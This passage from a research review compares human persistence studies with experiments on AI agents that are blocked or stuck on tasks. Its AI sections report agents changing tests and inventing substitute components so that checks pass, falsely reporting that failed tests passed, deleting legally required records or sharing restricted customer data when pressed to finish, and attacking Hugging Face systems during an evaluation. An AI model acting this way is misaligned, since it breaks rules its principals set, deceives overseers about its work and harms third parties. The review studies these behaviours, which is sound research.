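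Their comparison with real animals is stronger. In data from 208 mice and several groups of rats, they found that the simulation could match the size of the apparent sunk-cost effect only by getting wrong how the chance of staying depends on the time left. Time that animals spent deciding at the entrance also used up the session, but it had no such effect. Ott and colleagues reply that a different process may govern time at the entrance, since it brings the reward no closer. In *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, Kazinka and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when people were distracted by having to watch for a subtle change in a button's color, which a complete explanation based on selection would have to account for.

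The poor fit shows that the simulation leaves something out, but not that the missing part is a response to time spent. Researchers still read the pattern as sensitivity to sunk costs, as in *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, a study of mice.

Ott and colleagues proposed a better test, in which researchers change the remaining wait to a random length at a random moment, so that the time left no longer depends on which offer the animal accepted. In their simulations, the pattern disappeared for an animal that ignored the past and appeared for one that became more willing to keep waiting with every second it had waited. The test assumes that the old offer doesn't influence how the animal judges the new one.

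### Reading the logs of AI agents

Developers who study agents' trajectories face the same problem. Suppose runs that have reached step 100 are much less likely to stop in the next ten steps than runs that have reached step 10. The agent might have become attached to its work. But agents also stop early when a repair is trivial or plainly impossible, so the runs that reach step 100 are mostly on large tasks that were always going to take many steps. Repeating one task many times removes the differences between tasks, but some attempts will still start with a more promising plan than others.

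Developers can remove this selection effect in agents by writing the history themselves. They could write records of 5, 50 and 150 steps that all end at the same obstacle, and assign them at random to copies of one agent. No copy could have dropped out before that point. The extra steps should be routine, such as installing software, so that a longer record contains no more evidence about whether the obstacle can be overcome. If copies with longer records then persisted longer, past effort would be a plausible cause, though the length of the text might also affect the model.

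The same selection can distort comparisons between an agent before and after training. In the example of the two kinds of wait, suppose training only raises the agent's chance of abandoning a poor task at each step from 50% to 90%. Its chance of continuing past the first step falls from 70% to 50%. But among runs that survive the first step, the chance of continuing past the second rises from 76% to 82%, because fewer poor tasks are left. A developer who looked only at the longer runs would conclude that training had made the agent more persistent, even though it had made the agent quicker to quit.

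## The urge to resume interrupted tasks

Sunk-cost explanations trace persistence to what a person has already spent. In Berlin in the 1920s, the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his students studied another possible cause, that the person has not yet reached the goal. Lewin proposed that forming an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person carries out the intention. He called this tension a quasi-need because he thought it worked much like a real need such as hunger. It would push the person to finish even without a reminder from the surroundings.

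The idea predicts that people will remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones (the Zeigarnik effect) and will go back to them unprompted (the Ovsiankina effect). A person can remember a crossword she gave up on without wanting to finish it, so evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

### The Berlin experiments

Zeigarnik (1927), in *On Finished and Unfinished Tasks*, tested the prediction about memory. In her main experiment, 32 students did 22 small tasks, such as threading beads, drawing a vase and counting backward. She interrupted half of the tasks by handing over the next one when the student was most absorbed. Each task was interrupted for half the students and finished by the rest. She then asked the students what they had worked on. Van Bergen (1968) reanalyzed the results in *Task interruption* and found that the median student recalled three more unfinished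 tasks than finished ones.

Zeigarnik also tested other explanations. Being startled might have fixed the interrupted tasks in memory, so in one version she interrupted every task but let people complete half of them. In two others, she told people either that they would return to the interrupted task or that they would not. In all three versions, people still remembered the unfinished tasks better.

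Maria Ovsiankina's 1928 experiment tested whether people would resume interrupted tasks. She interrupted 28 people during similar tasks, either by giving them a new task or by staging an accident, such as dropping a box of paperclips and asking for help. Then she pretended to be busy with her notes and watched. Van Bergen reports that people resumed all 47 tasks interrupted by apparent accident. They resumed 79% of the 94 interrupted openly within 20 seconds of finishing the new task. People were most likely to resume when interrupted near the beginning, which is hard to explain by sunk costs because they had invested least at that point.

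Participants in Ovsiankina's experiment who resumed one task without objection learned that she allowed it, so their later resumptions were not independent evidence. The experiment also did not settle a dispute with the psychologist Narziss Ach, who held that an intention takes effect when a person meets the cue she has linked to it. Ovsiankina took Ach's theory to predict that people would not resume their tasks, since the cue would not reappear. But they could resume only if the materials were still within reach, and a half-finished drawing might itself be a cue.

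### What later studies found

*Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) combined 59 publications in which researchers had interrupted people's tasks. Thirty-eight measured memory, 20 measured resumption and one measured both. People remembered interrupted tasks no better than finished ones, recalling on average 0.99 interrupted tasks for every finished one, whether or not the average included Zeigarnik's own study.

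Part of Zeigarnik's result came from how she averaged her data. She calculated each person's ratio of interrupted to finished tasks recalled, then averaged the ratios, which exaggerates any advantage for interrupted tasks. If one person recalls six interrupted tasks and three finished ones, and another recalls three and six, their ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, although together they recalled nine of each kind. Zeigarnik's method gave 1.9 for her students. Dividing their average recall of interrupted tasks by their average recall of finished ones gives 1.61, which is still far above what most later researchers found.

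Ghibellini and Meier suggest that professors had more authority in the 1920s, so students became more involved in the tasks. Their figures give this little support. The ratio of interrupted to completed tasks recalled was lowest, at 0.88, when researchers created pressure to perform, and highest, at 1.07, when the atmosphere was relaxed. Van Bergen also describes Zeigarnik's relationship with her students as friendly and unconstrained. In several of van Bergen's own experiments, the result depended heavily on which set of tasks the researchers interrupted, because some tasks are easier to remember than others. There may still be a small Zeigarnik effect under particular conditions, and a calculation limited to eight publications gave an effect size of 0.15.

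The evidence for resumption is better. Across 21 publications, people resumed interrupted tasks 67% of the time, with rates in individual studies ranging from 36% to 100%. Ghibellini and Meier compare the average with a chance rate of 50%, but there is no reason to expect people with no urge to resume to do so half the time. Some researchers left people alone with the unfinished task, which a bored person might pick up anyway. Others gave people new work and recorded whether they resisted it. Because the methods differed so much, Ghibellini and Meier treat the 67% as a rough estimate. They may also have missed relevant studies because they searched for only a few terms, such as the names of the two effects.

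A better comparison is with tasks that people have finished. In *Gamifying Intention Memory*, Ghibellini and Meier had 96 people play 16 simple video games, half of which stopped midway with a message that time had run out. The players then picked games to play again, and 52% of their picks were interrupted games. After adjusting for how much people enjoyed each game, the researchers found that the odds of picking a game were 1.34 times as high if it had been interrupted. Interruption therefore had a real but weak effect, and enjoyment mattered more. The players were also asked what they would like to replay, whereas Ovsiankina's participants went back to their tasks unprompted.

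One effect can also occur without the other in the same person. In a 1969 study, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe memory loss, sometimes resumed a puzzle they could not remember starting. They may have done so out of boredom during the 20-minute wait, but if some did resume because the puzzle was unfinished, resuming did not require conscious memory of the task.

### Whether a plan removes the pull

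According to Lewin, the tension should last until the person reaches the goal. E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister challenged this in 2011. In their experiments, people thinking about unfulfilled goals had more intrusive thoughts while reading and did worse on unrelated anagrams. Making a specific plan for the goal removed these effects. However, the experiments mostly measured distraction, and someone with a good plan is probably more likely to return to the goal. A plan may stop intrusive thoughts about a goal without weakening the intention to reach it.

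Bechtel and Sroka's 1966 experiment came closer to the question of resumption. They interrupted 178 students who were stringing beads and studied the effect of a work plan. Ghibellini and Meier give a resumption rate of about 50%, one of the lowest in their collection. But this rate is an average over all the conditions, so it does not show the plan's effect.

### Where an agent's unfinished goal is stored

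An unfinished goal can persist from one run of a language model to the next only in text or in the model's weights, because the model has no tension that lasts between runs.

- **Context:** The instruction and the record of earlier steps last until the run ends or the harness removes them.
- **Task lists:** Many harnesses keep a list of steps and show it to the model repeatedly, so an unfinished item works as a standing reminder.
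- **Saved notes:** A later run may read a file left by an earlier one, which can bring back a goal after days.
- **Habits:** These lie in the weights and outlast every run, but they need not include any record of a particular job.

This arrangement resembles Ach's theory more than Lewin's, because text and habits affect the model only when the harness runs it with something to respond to. A harness can still imitate Lewin's tension by restarting an agent until every item on its list is complete. The pressure then comes from the software, and deleting an item removes the pressure to finish it.

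A written plan may therefore have opposite effects on people and agents. It can help a person think less about an unfinished goal, but it may be the only thing that preserves the goal for an agent, so an outdated list could lead a later run to resume work that the user has canceled.

### Replacing an agent's task

Habits are harder to inspect than lists and notes. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, looked for them by replacing the task description partway through recorded runs, leaving the history and current situation unchanged. Suppose an agent was shopping for a blue shirt and its next recorded action was to select blue. The researchers change the task to buying a red shirt. If the model still selects blue, they count a leftover action. They checked that each old action was unsuitable for the new task and that the new task was still achievable.

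They used three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores described in text), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (an online store). They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 200 updates of ordinary reinforcement learning in each environment. The method scored eight attempts at a task against one another. Song and colleagues used a similar method with four attempts.

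They also trained versions of the model on contrasting tasks. They copied about 30% of the responses that had scored below their group's average and paired each copy with a similar but different task description. Training then made the response less likely under that description too. The table shows the share of responses that repeated the old action after the task changed.

| Environment | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with contrasting tasks |
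|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.37% | 12.55% | 8.57% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.48% | 2.56% | 1.12% |
| WebShop | 10.00% | 34.77% | 28.37% |

Ordinary training increased leftover actions in all three environments. Training with contrasting tasks removed about a quarter of the increase in WebShop, a third in ALFWorld and two-thirds in ScienceWorld. The ScienceWorld counts are small, however. Out of 625 responses, the number with leftover actions rose from 3 to 16 after ordinary training, but only to 7 with contrasting tasks. The models trained with contrasting tasks also completed more tasks of kinds they had not seen in training. In ALFWorld, for example, their success rate was 59.4%, compared with 46.7% after ordinary training.

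Part of the increase in leftover actions may come from better formatting. Liu and colleagues counted malformed responses as not repeating the old action, so a model that learned to format its answers properly could show more leftover actions for that reason alone. The figures also seem to come from one training run per condition, and all are for one small model.

The effect doesn't require reward. When the researchers trained seven models to imitate recorded runs, leftover actions increased in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. With either method, if the situation nearly always predicts the right action in training, the model can do well while making little use of the task description.

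### Old routine or old goal

An action left over from an old goal could come from a habit of continuing the routine just as easily as from loyalty to the goal. Someone making coffee might hear that her guest wants tea and still pour the water over the coffee grounds, because that step followed so naturally from the last one that she took it without checking.

Several details in Liu and colleagues' study support the habit explanation. They replaced the old description completely, so the model could only infer the old goal from the record. In another test, they replaced the description with "xxxx" and told five existing models that they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted without asking in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld. It did so 99.7% of the time when the record suggested a specific next step, but only 28.9% of the time when it had yet to choose something such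 as an object or a destination. The model was mostly responding to cues, as Ach would have expected.

A model can also infer a missing goal from its earlier actions. In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was missing, reasoned that it had probably selected gray curtains because the user wanted gray, and bought them. But in another case, after a different kind of training, Qwen3-8B correctly restated its new task of putting two cellphones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A mistaken belief about the goal is a less natural explanation for the second case.

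The experiment measured only the next action, so it can't show whether the model would keep finding ways to reach the old goal, as someone attached to it would. No one told the model that the task had changed or that it should stop, so the results also don't show whether it would disobey a user who canceled the old task.

Researchers could separate routine from goal by creating a situation in which the old routine no longer achieves the old goal. Suppose an agent is about to put a phone in a drawer when the user says, "Forget the drawer. Put the phone in the safe." At the same moment, the researchers lock the drawer and put its key on a shelf in another room.

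| What the agent does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Goes to the safe | It follows the new task |
| Tries the drawer, fails, then goes to the safe | It continued the old routine |
| Fetches the key, opens the drawer and puts the phone inside | It is still pursuing the old goal |

Fetching the key makes sense only as a means to the old goal. The training tasks must not include locked drawers, or fetching keys could be a routine too. Researchers would test copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. If training increased only the failed attempts to open the drawer, it would have strengthened a habit, whereas more trips for the key would suggest attachment to the goal.

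A check based on Ovsiankina's design could test whether the agent later returns to the interrupted task. After putting the phone in the safe, the agent could use its remaining steps or end the run. Some copies would be told that the drawer task was canceled, and others that it was on hold, in which case the user might want them to return to it. A third set would finish the drawer task before getting the new one, to show how often agents revisit old work for no particular reason. Deleting the old instruction and record from the context of further copies would show whether any return depended on that text.

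## Persistence on unsolvable tasks in people and AI agents

Ovsiankina's participants could finish the drawings and puzzles they went back to, but researchers who want to find out when someone will stop often use a task that nobody can finish. Every attempt then ends with the person giving up or running out of time. On a solvable task, the time spent depends on ability as well as persistence, because a skilled person finishes early while a less skilled one keeps working.

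Tasks can be unsolvable in different ways, and the type of task limits which responses a researcher can observe. With a puzzle that has no solution, a person can only try again or quit. If an agent could repair a program but lacks permission to change the files, it can also ask someone for access. If the only way to complete a job is to break a rule, the agent can break it.

### What a long attempt can mean

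Measuring persistence by how long someone works on an unsolvable task has a serious flaw. Someone who works on it for a long time may be tenacious, or may not have realized that it is hopeless.

Suppose three people are equally tenacious, in that each will quit a puzzle once she thinks there is less than a 10% chance it has a solution. The first thinks there is a 50% chance at the start, and that an attempt at a solvable puzzle succeeds 30% of the time. She quits after 7 failures. The second trusts the experimenter and starts at 90%, so she quits after 13. The third starts at 50% but thinks attempts at a solvable puzzle succeed only 10% of the time. Each failure therefore lowers her estimate less, and she quits after 21.

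Experimenters usually hide that a task is unsolvable, so participants have good reason to start out believing they can solve it. So does an agent whose developers removed unsolved tasks from its training set. Researchers can better separate this belief from persistence by asking people to estimate their chances as they work, or by deciding in advance what evidence is enough to show that a task is hopeless.

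### Expectations of success

In a 1961 experiment on how expectations affect persistence, the psychologist Norman Feather gave students a figure to trace without lifting the pencil or going over any line twice, which was impossible. He told some that 70% of students could do it and others that only 5% could. Students with a strong wish to achieve and little anxiety about tests persisted longer if they thought the puzzle was easy. Students with a weak wish to achieve and a lot of anxiety about tests persisted longer if they thought it was very hard.

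Feather explained this with John Atkinson's theory of motivation, in which a task's appeal is the chance of success multiplied by the value of success. Success is worth more when it is less likely, so if P is the chance of success, the appeal is proportional to P × (1 − P). For a student who starts with an estimate of 0.7, this product is 0.21. As she fails, her estimate drops to 0.5 and the product rises to its maximum of 0.25, so early failures make the puzzle more attractive. For a student who starts at 0.05, the product is about 0.05 and falls with every failure. For an anxious student, the same product measures how much she dreads the task, so she minds a very hard puzzle, which nobody will think badly of her for failing, less than a moderately hard one.

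A second study, *Persistence at a difficult task with alternative task of intermediate difficulty* (Feather, 1963), tested 60 men one at a time on an unsolvable task described to them as very difficult. They could switch at any time to a similar task described as moderately difficult. Among men with a strong wish to achieve and little anxiety, those who began with higher estimates of their chances persisted longer. Among the anxious men, the estimates made no difference.

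The men's estimates tended to rise at first and fall only after repeated failure. If failures carry no other information, an estimate should fall after the first one. The early rise suggests that the men thought they were learning how the task worked. Someone who believes this will persist longer on a hopeless task, and nobody could tell just from how long they persisted that a mistaken belief was the reason.

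Researchers could vary an agent's expectations in the same way, by telling some copies that most agents solve a task and others that few do. If this changed how long the copies kept trying on an impossible task, the agent's persistence would depend partly on what it believes about the task.

### Radishes, chocolate and willpower

Roy Baumeister and his colleagues used similar tracing puzzles in an experiment on self-control, reported in *Ego depletion* (1998). They seated hungry students in front of fresh chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes, and asked some of them to eat only the radishes. Those students then gave up on unsolvable puzzles after about 8 minutes on average. Students who had been free to eat the chocolate lasted about 19 minutes, and those who had seen no food lasted about 21.

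Baumeister's group concluded that acts of self-control draw on a common resource. FORRT's *Ego Depletion* describes willpower as a limited resource that people can use up. In a second experiment in the 1998 paper, people also quit sooner after making a meaningful personal choice.

The theory has not held up well. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same preregistered experiment on more than 2,000 people and found no effect. A 2021 project led by Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with Baumeister on the theory, tested about 3,500 people in 36 laboratories and found an effect size of 0.06, which is close to zero.

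In Unsafe Science's *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a supporter of ego depletion who was consulted on one multi-laboratory test argues that its organizers wanted a quick procedure, which doesn't tire people enough. This may be true of some tests, but the students in the radish experiment had to resist the chocolate for only about five minutes, so the original effect didn't seem to need a long procedure.

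The 2016 project measured reaction times on a computer task, so it did not directly test whether people quit puzzles sooner. It counts against the general theory more than against the radish result. But the radish result comes from 67 students, and without the theory there is little reason to expect it to generalize.

Agents do not tire, so a shortage of willpower would not explain why one gave up sooner late in a long run.

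### When failure teaches people to give up

Repeated failure can also make an animal or person stop trying on tasks they could complete. In a 1967 experiment by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, one group of dogs received electric shocks that they could end by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received shocks of the same length as a partner in the first group, but nothing it did affected them. A day later, the researchers put the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. Dogs in the first group learned to escape, but most of those in the second did not. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness.

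Donald Hiroto and Seligman found a similar effect in students in 1975. Some students worked on unsolvable problems and others on solvable ones. The first group later did worse on anagrams and was worse at turning off a loud noise by moving a hand. The noise task had little in common with the problems, so this was far transfer of giving up.

Failure doesn't always have this effect on people. Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm argued in 1975 that people who expect to have control try harder after a little failure and become helpless only after a lot of it. This fits Feather's study, in which the men's estimates rose at first.

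In 2016, Maier and Seligman revised their explanation of helplessness. They proposed that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged stress, and that animals instead learn that they have control. Dogs that first experienced shocks they could escape were later less likely to become helpless. On this account, success after difficulty protects an animal against giving up, which agrees with the finding that rats persist longer if they have sometimes found food after failing.

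An agent could hardly learn helplessness from the kind of training Song and colleagues used, because it learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails.

### Coding agents that cannot continue alone

Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark ImpasseBench to measure an agent's persistence after it has good evidence that it is stuck. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten software projects and introduced one of twelve conditions into each run. Some conditions, such as a source folder that the agent has no permission to change, require outside help. Others only prevent testing, so the agent should save its repair and say that it is untested. Some faults go away if the agent tries again, and in one condition the reported bug does not exist. Agents therefore do badly if they quit at the first error or never quit.

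For each condition that doesn't clear on a retry, the researchers decided in advance what evidence was enough to establish it. For example, to establish that a folder is off limits, the agent must have had an edit refused and must also have either checked who owns the folder or tried and failed to change its permissions. A program then found the step at which each run met this standard. Every run had a limit of 80 steps.

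The researchers collected 19,371 runs from eight models, about half of them with an ordinary set of tools. In the ordinary-tool runs that required outside help, the agents gathered sufficient evidence 98.6% of the time, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of gathering that evidence, and 33.5% used the whole budget.

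In the other runs, the agent also had a tool it could use to describe the problem, ask a person for help and end the run. Among pairs of runs in which the agent had gathered sufficient evidence both with and without the tool, the tool reduced the share that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The table shows the changes for each model on faults that required outside help.

| Model | Runs using up the budget (change in percentage points) | Calls after sufficient evidence (change) | Runs that asked for help |
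|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | −73.3 | −45.0 | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −64.6 | −30.4 | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −40.0 | −42.4 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −36.6 | −30.4 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | −8.9 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | −6.8 | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | −0.2 | −4.2 | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −0.6 | −0.9 | 19.7% |

The agents gathered the evidence at the same point with and without the tool, so the tool did not help them diagnose the fault. This suggests that much of the extra work did not happen because the agents failed to notice the problem. However, the tool came with instructions to use it for faults that the agent could not fix, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of permission to hand over the work. Agents without the tool could already end a run and mark the work as unverified.

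The tool had almost no effect on Qwen3-Coder 30B, but this model had used up its budget in fewer than 1% of runs, usually submitting unverified work instead. Part of its problem seems to have been a failure to put the evidence together. When the harness pointed out patterns of errors that suggested a lasting fault, the share of runs in which the model asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. In this test, asking for help led the harness to remove the fault, and the share of repairs the model completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

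Models from the same developer behaved alike. Neither GPT-5.6 model ever used up its budget, the two Qwen models rarely did, and both Gemini models often did. This would make sense if training shapes how an agent responds to being stuck. But three pairs of models are weak evidence, and models from one developer have more in common than their training to finish tasks.

The researchers classed some of the agents' requests as unsafe, such as attempts to weaken the tests. These appeared in 3.89% of runs without the tool and 0.68% of runs with it. Every unsafe request came after the agent had sufficient evidence, but this timing is less telling than it sounds. Most of the run came after that point, and an agent has little reason to look for a way around an obstacle it hasn't met.

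Making it easier to stop also had a small drawback. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help with a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, so it failed a repair it could have attempted.

### Telling an agent not to leave a task unfinished

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, studied persistence that comes from instructions. They wrote three jobs that an agent could complete only by breaking a documented rule. One was to bring a store of records under its size limit, which meant deleting records the law required the company to keep. Another was to release software that lacked the necessary approval. The third was to send a partner a customer list that included people whose data the company's privacy policy did not allow it to share. The agent could always stop and report the conflict.

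In the persistence condition, the researchers added a line telling the agent to see the task through. If it tried to stop before reaching the goal, the harness prompted it to continue, up to six times. Each of four models did each job 16 times with this pressure and 16 times without. A program checked the final state of the files for violations. Agents broke the rule in 56 of 192 runs (29.2%) without the pressure and in 112 of 192 (58.3%) with it. The rate rose for all four models. For the only commercial one, GPT-5.6 Luna, it rose from 0% to 27.1%.

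The researchers then maintained the pressure and added a simulated user, who replied whenever the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop.

| Condition | Three open models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No added pressure, no user | 38.9% | 0% |
| Added pressure, no user | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Added pressure, user gives no response | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Added pressure, user says to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
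| Added pressure, user expresses trust and tells the agent to handle it | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Added pressure, user asks why the agent acted as it did | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a questioning user brings violations back to about the level seen without added pressure, while quiet users leave them high. The figures are less clear than this conclusion suggests. For the open models, results with the questioning user were only 5.5 points better than with the silent one, which could easily be chance with 144 runs in each condition. The clear difference is between the questioning user and the one who expressed trust. Most of that difference came from the record-store job, and on the customer-list job results were equally good with both users. The conditions with a user also paused the agent's first change for approval, so they differed from the others in more than what the user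 said.

It is also unclear how much of the increase is persistence. An agent that stops, reports the conflict and breaks the rule only after the harness tells it to carry on may be giving in to pressure. Similarly, when people in Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiments wanted to stop giving what they thought were electric shocks to another person, the experimenter used scripted prompts to urge them on, and many continued. Lee and colleagues could separate the two explanations by reporting how often agents broke the rule before the first reminder.

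The same pressure helped on solvable problems. On ten optimization problems, the three open models submitted a valid solution in 78.9% of runs with the pressure and 60.0% without it. They also made about two and a half times as many tool calls with it. The gains stopped after the fourth reminder. A developer who tested only solvable problems would see the benefit but not the violations.

Lee and colleagues caution that they produced persistence with a harness, whereas developers may have produced it through training in the cases that motivated the study. They don't claim that the two are the same. An instruction to finish applies to whatever task comes with it, so its effect on office jobs doesn't show that tenacity trained on programming would spread to office jobs.

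### Shortcuts on impossible tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack grew out of agents' attempts to get a passing score on impossible tasks.

ImpossibleBench, published by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini in 2025, tests such behavior under controlled conditions. It differs from the similarly named ImpasseBench in what blocks the agent. Each task asks for a software repair but includes a test that contradicts the description, so a correct repair fails. The agent can pass only by taking a shortcut that the instructions forbid, such as changing the test. Any pass therefore shows that the agent took a shortcut, and an honest agent has to report that the task is impossible.

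Models vary greatly on these tasks. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven of the tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the prompt contained no extra cues, none of the three changed the protected test in 46 valid runs, but they differed in how they ended their runs. With strict instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 always referred the conflict to a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol rarely did. With instructions closer to the original benchmark's, which tell the agent to stop if a test is flawed, none of the models referred the problem to anyone. Instructions can thus change how an agent gives up without affecting whether it cheats.

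Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of runs when working alone. When told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. Watching others fail had a smaller effect. Of the agents who saw the honest work of six teammates fail, 14% cheated, while none did with an empty record. The statement about acceptance did not make the problem harder, so an agent's use of shortcuts depends on what it thinks the developer will accept as well as on failure.

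*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report, describes agents that had to set up software that needed a component they could not obtain. With no rule against it, one agent invented a substitute in all 16 runs, which made the tests pass. With a rule in its prompt, it still invented one in 15 of 24 runs. A simpler agent that had a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem never did so in 16 runs. The samples are small, but like the ImpasseBench results, these suggest that agents are less likely to take shortcuts when they have an acceptable way to stop.

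### A signal that the task is going badly

Failure may also change a model's internal state in a way that makes it more likely to take a shortcut. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for such a change in three open models. They had each model write short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and subtracted the average for stories where the task went well from the average for stories where it went badly. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, and activations further along it are a stronger sign that a task is going badly.

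To check the signal, the researchers showed the models a sentence stating how many times a repair had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The signal rose with the number of failures until about ten, then leveled off, but it did not rise with the number of seconds.

In Qwen3.6-27B, the signal rose during the ten turns before the model cheated on ImpossibleBench, and barely changed in runs where it did not cheat. In a randomly chosen pair of one cheating run and one honest run, the cheating run would have the larger rise 77% of the time. But no particular level led to cheating, since 73% of honest runs at some point reached the level at which the other runs typically cheated. The signal fell sharply after the model cheated and stayed high in runs that kept failing honestly.

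The researchers then changed the signal by adding or subtracting the direction while the model worked. On a task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount reduced cheating to 39%. The model still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but in runs where it did not cheat, it persisted with honest but futile repairs until it reached the limit. On another task, adding the same amount raised cheating from 41% to 87%, and the model abandoned honest repairs sooner.

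Subtracting twice as much eliminated cheating, but for a worse reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed, and an agent that doesn't register a failure can't respond sensibly to it.

The signal worked differently in the other two models:

- In GPT-OSS-20B, it was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated, so it could not distinguish the two. Subtracting it reduced cheating on another set of programming tasks from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating.
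- In Gemma-4-31B, it rose before cheating on ImpossibleBench, though less clearly than in Qwen. Adding or subtracting it changed the rate of cheating there but had no effect on a set of business tasks, where the instructions were unclear about whether the shortcut was allowed.

The researchers' changes to the signal in Qwen were about ten times as large as its natural rise before cheating, so ordinary changes in the signal probably account for only part of the cheating. There is no reason yet to assume that other models have a signal that works the same way.

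### Persistence, shortcuts or giving up

People respond to failure in all three ways. Feather's men became more hopeful before losing hope, and Hiroto and Seligman's students did worse even on solvable problems. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compare the rise in their signal with a 2004 finding by Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma that people who missed a goal were more likely to overstate their results, especially if they missed it narrowly. In Eisenberger's experiments, students who had practiced hard problems cheated less on nearly impossible ones.

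How long people persist depends partly on their alternatives. A student given an unsolvable puzzle can quit with little consequence, because the experimenter will thank her and let her go. Many agents have had no such option, because their training gives a correct report that a task is impossible the same zero as a failure. In ImpasseBench and in Matter's experiments, agents often stopped when they had a clear and acceptable way to do so. Their persistence therefore seems to reflect how they weigh the available ways to end a task more than a general unwillingness to quit.

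Agents can also stop too soon. Matter cites a benchmark in which 102 of 181 failures to set up software happened because the agent wrongly concluded that the setup was complete and stopped early. An agent can stop early on solvable tasks and still use up its budget on blocked ones, because both errors can come from misjudging its progress.

None of these experiments compared an agent before and after training, so they don't show whether trained tenacity spreads. Researchers could use the same tasks to find out if they recorded how each run ended. Suppose an agent attempts a blocked web research task 100 times before it is trained on software repair. It asks for help in 60 runs, uses up its budget in 30 and takes a shortcut in 10. After training, it asks for help in 40, uses up its budget in 20 and takes a shortcut in 40. A researcher who counted only the runs that used up the budget would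 conclude that the agent had become less persistent, even though it was now less likely to accept that it could not finish the task.

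## Whether training on one kind of task changes an agent's general character

If a model is trained on software repair and then persists longer at web research too, the training might have strengthened a trait that affects everything the model does, much as a person who became more conscientious would work differently at home and in the office. Researchers call it persona-level generalization when narrow training changes a model's general character and so changes its behavior on unrelated prompts. They have found this with several traits, and if persistence is another, trained tenacity could spread to tasks very different from the training.

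### Why a trait may be easier to learn than a habit

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing. Inferring what sort of person is writing improves its predictions, since a patient teacher and a con artist would finish the same sentence differently. According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, models learn to represent many such characters and pick one that suits the text. Later training makes a helpful assistant the usual choice. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews this account and the experiments behind it.

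Training on a narrow set of examples can either teach a model a new habit for similar situations or strengthen a trait that the model already represents and that makes all the examples more likely. If it strengthens a trait, the model's behavior should change everywhere.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to some questions unrelated to programming, while models fine-tuned on secure code did not. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. They first reported a rate of about 20% for such answers from GPT-4o on their main questions. Beckmann and Butlin give a rate of 50%, but the rate depends heavily on the model and the questions.

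In one control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not make the model broadly misaligned. The assistant wrote the same code as in the original experiment, but doing so no longer suggested a malicious character.

A general change may also be easier to learn than a narrow one, because the model doesn't have to recognize when to apply it. Beckmann and Butlin note that some kinds of fine-tuning can add the same set of numbers to the model's internal state whatever the prompt, which amounts to strengthening a trait. Soligo and colleagues compared general and narrow solutions in 2026 and found that models learned the general ones much more easily.

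Forgetting could produce similar results. Developers train models to be safe after the models have learned from human writing, and further training can wear that safety training away. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The answers that readers had rated worst caused more misalignment, but even the answers with the most votes caused some. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to suggest a malicious character, so forgetting may explain some of this misalignment.

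Training on software repair could make a model work longer on tasks in other domains in two ways. It might make the model more like the stubborn, diligent people in the writing it learned from, or it might erode earlier training to ask before acting.

### Finding a trait inside a model

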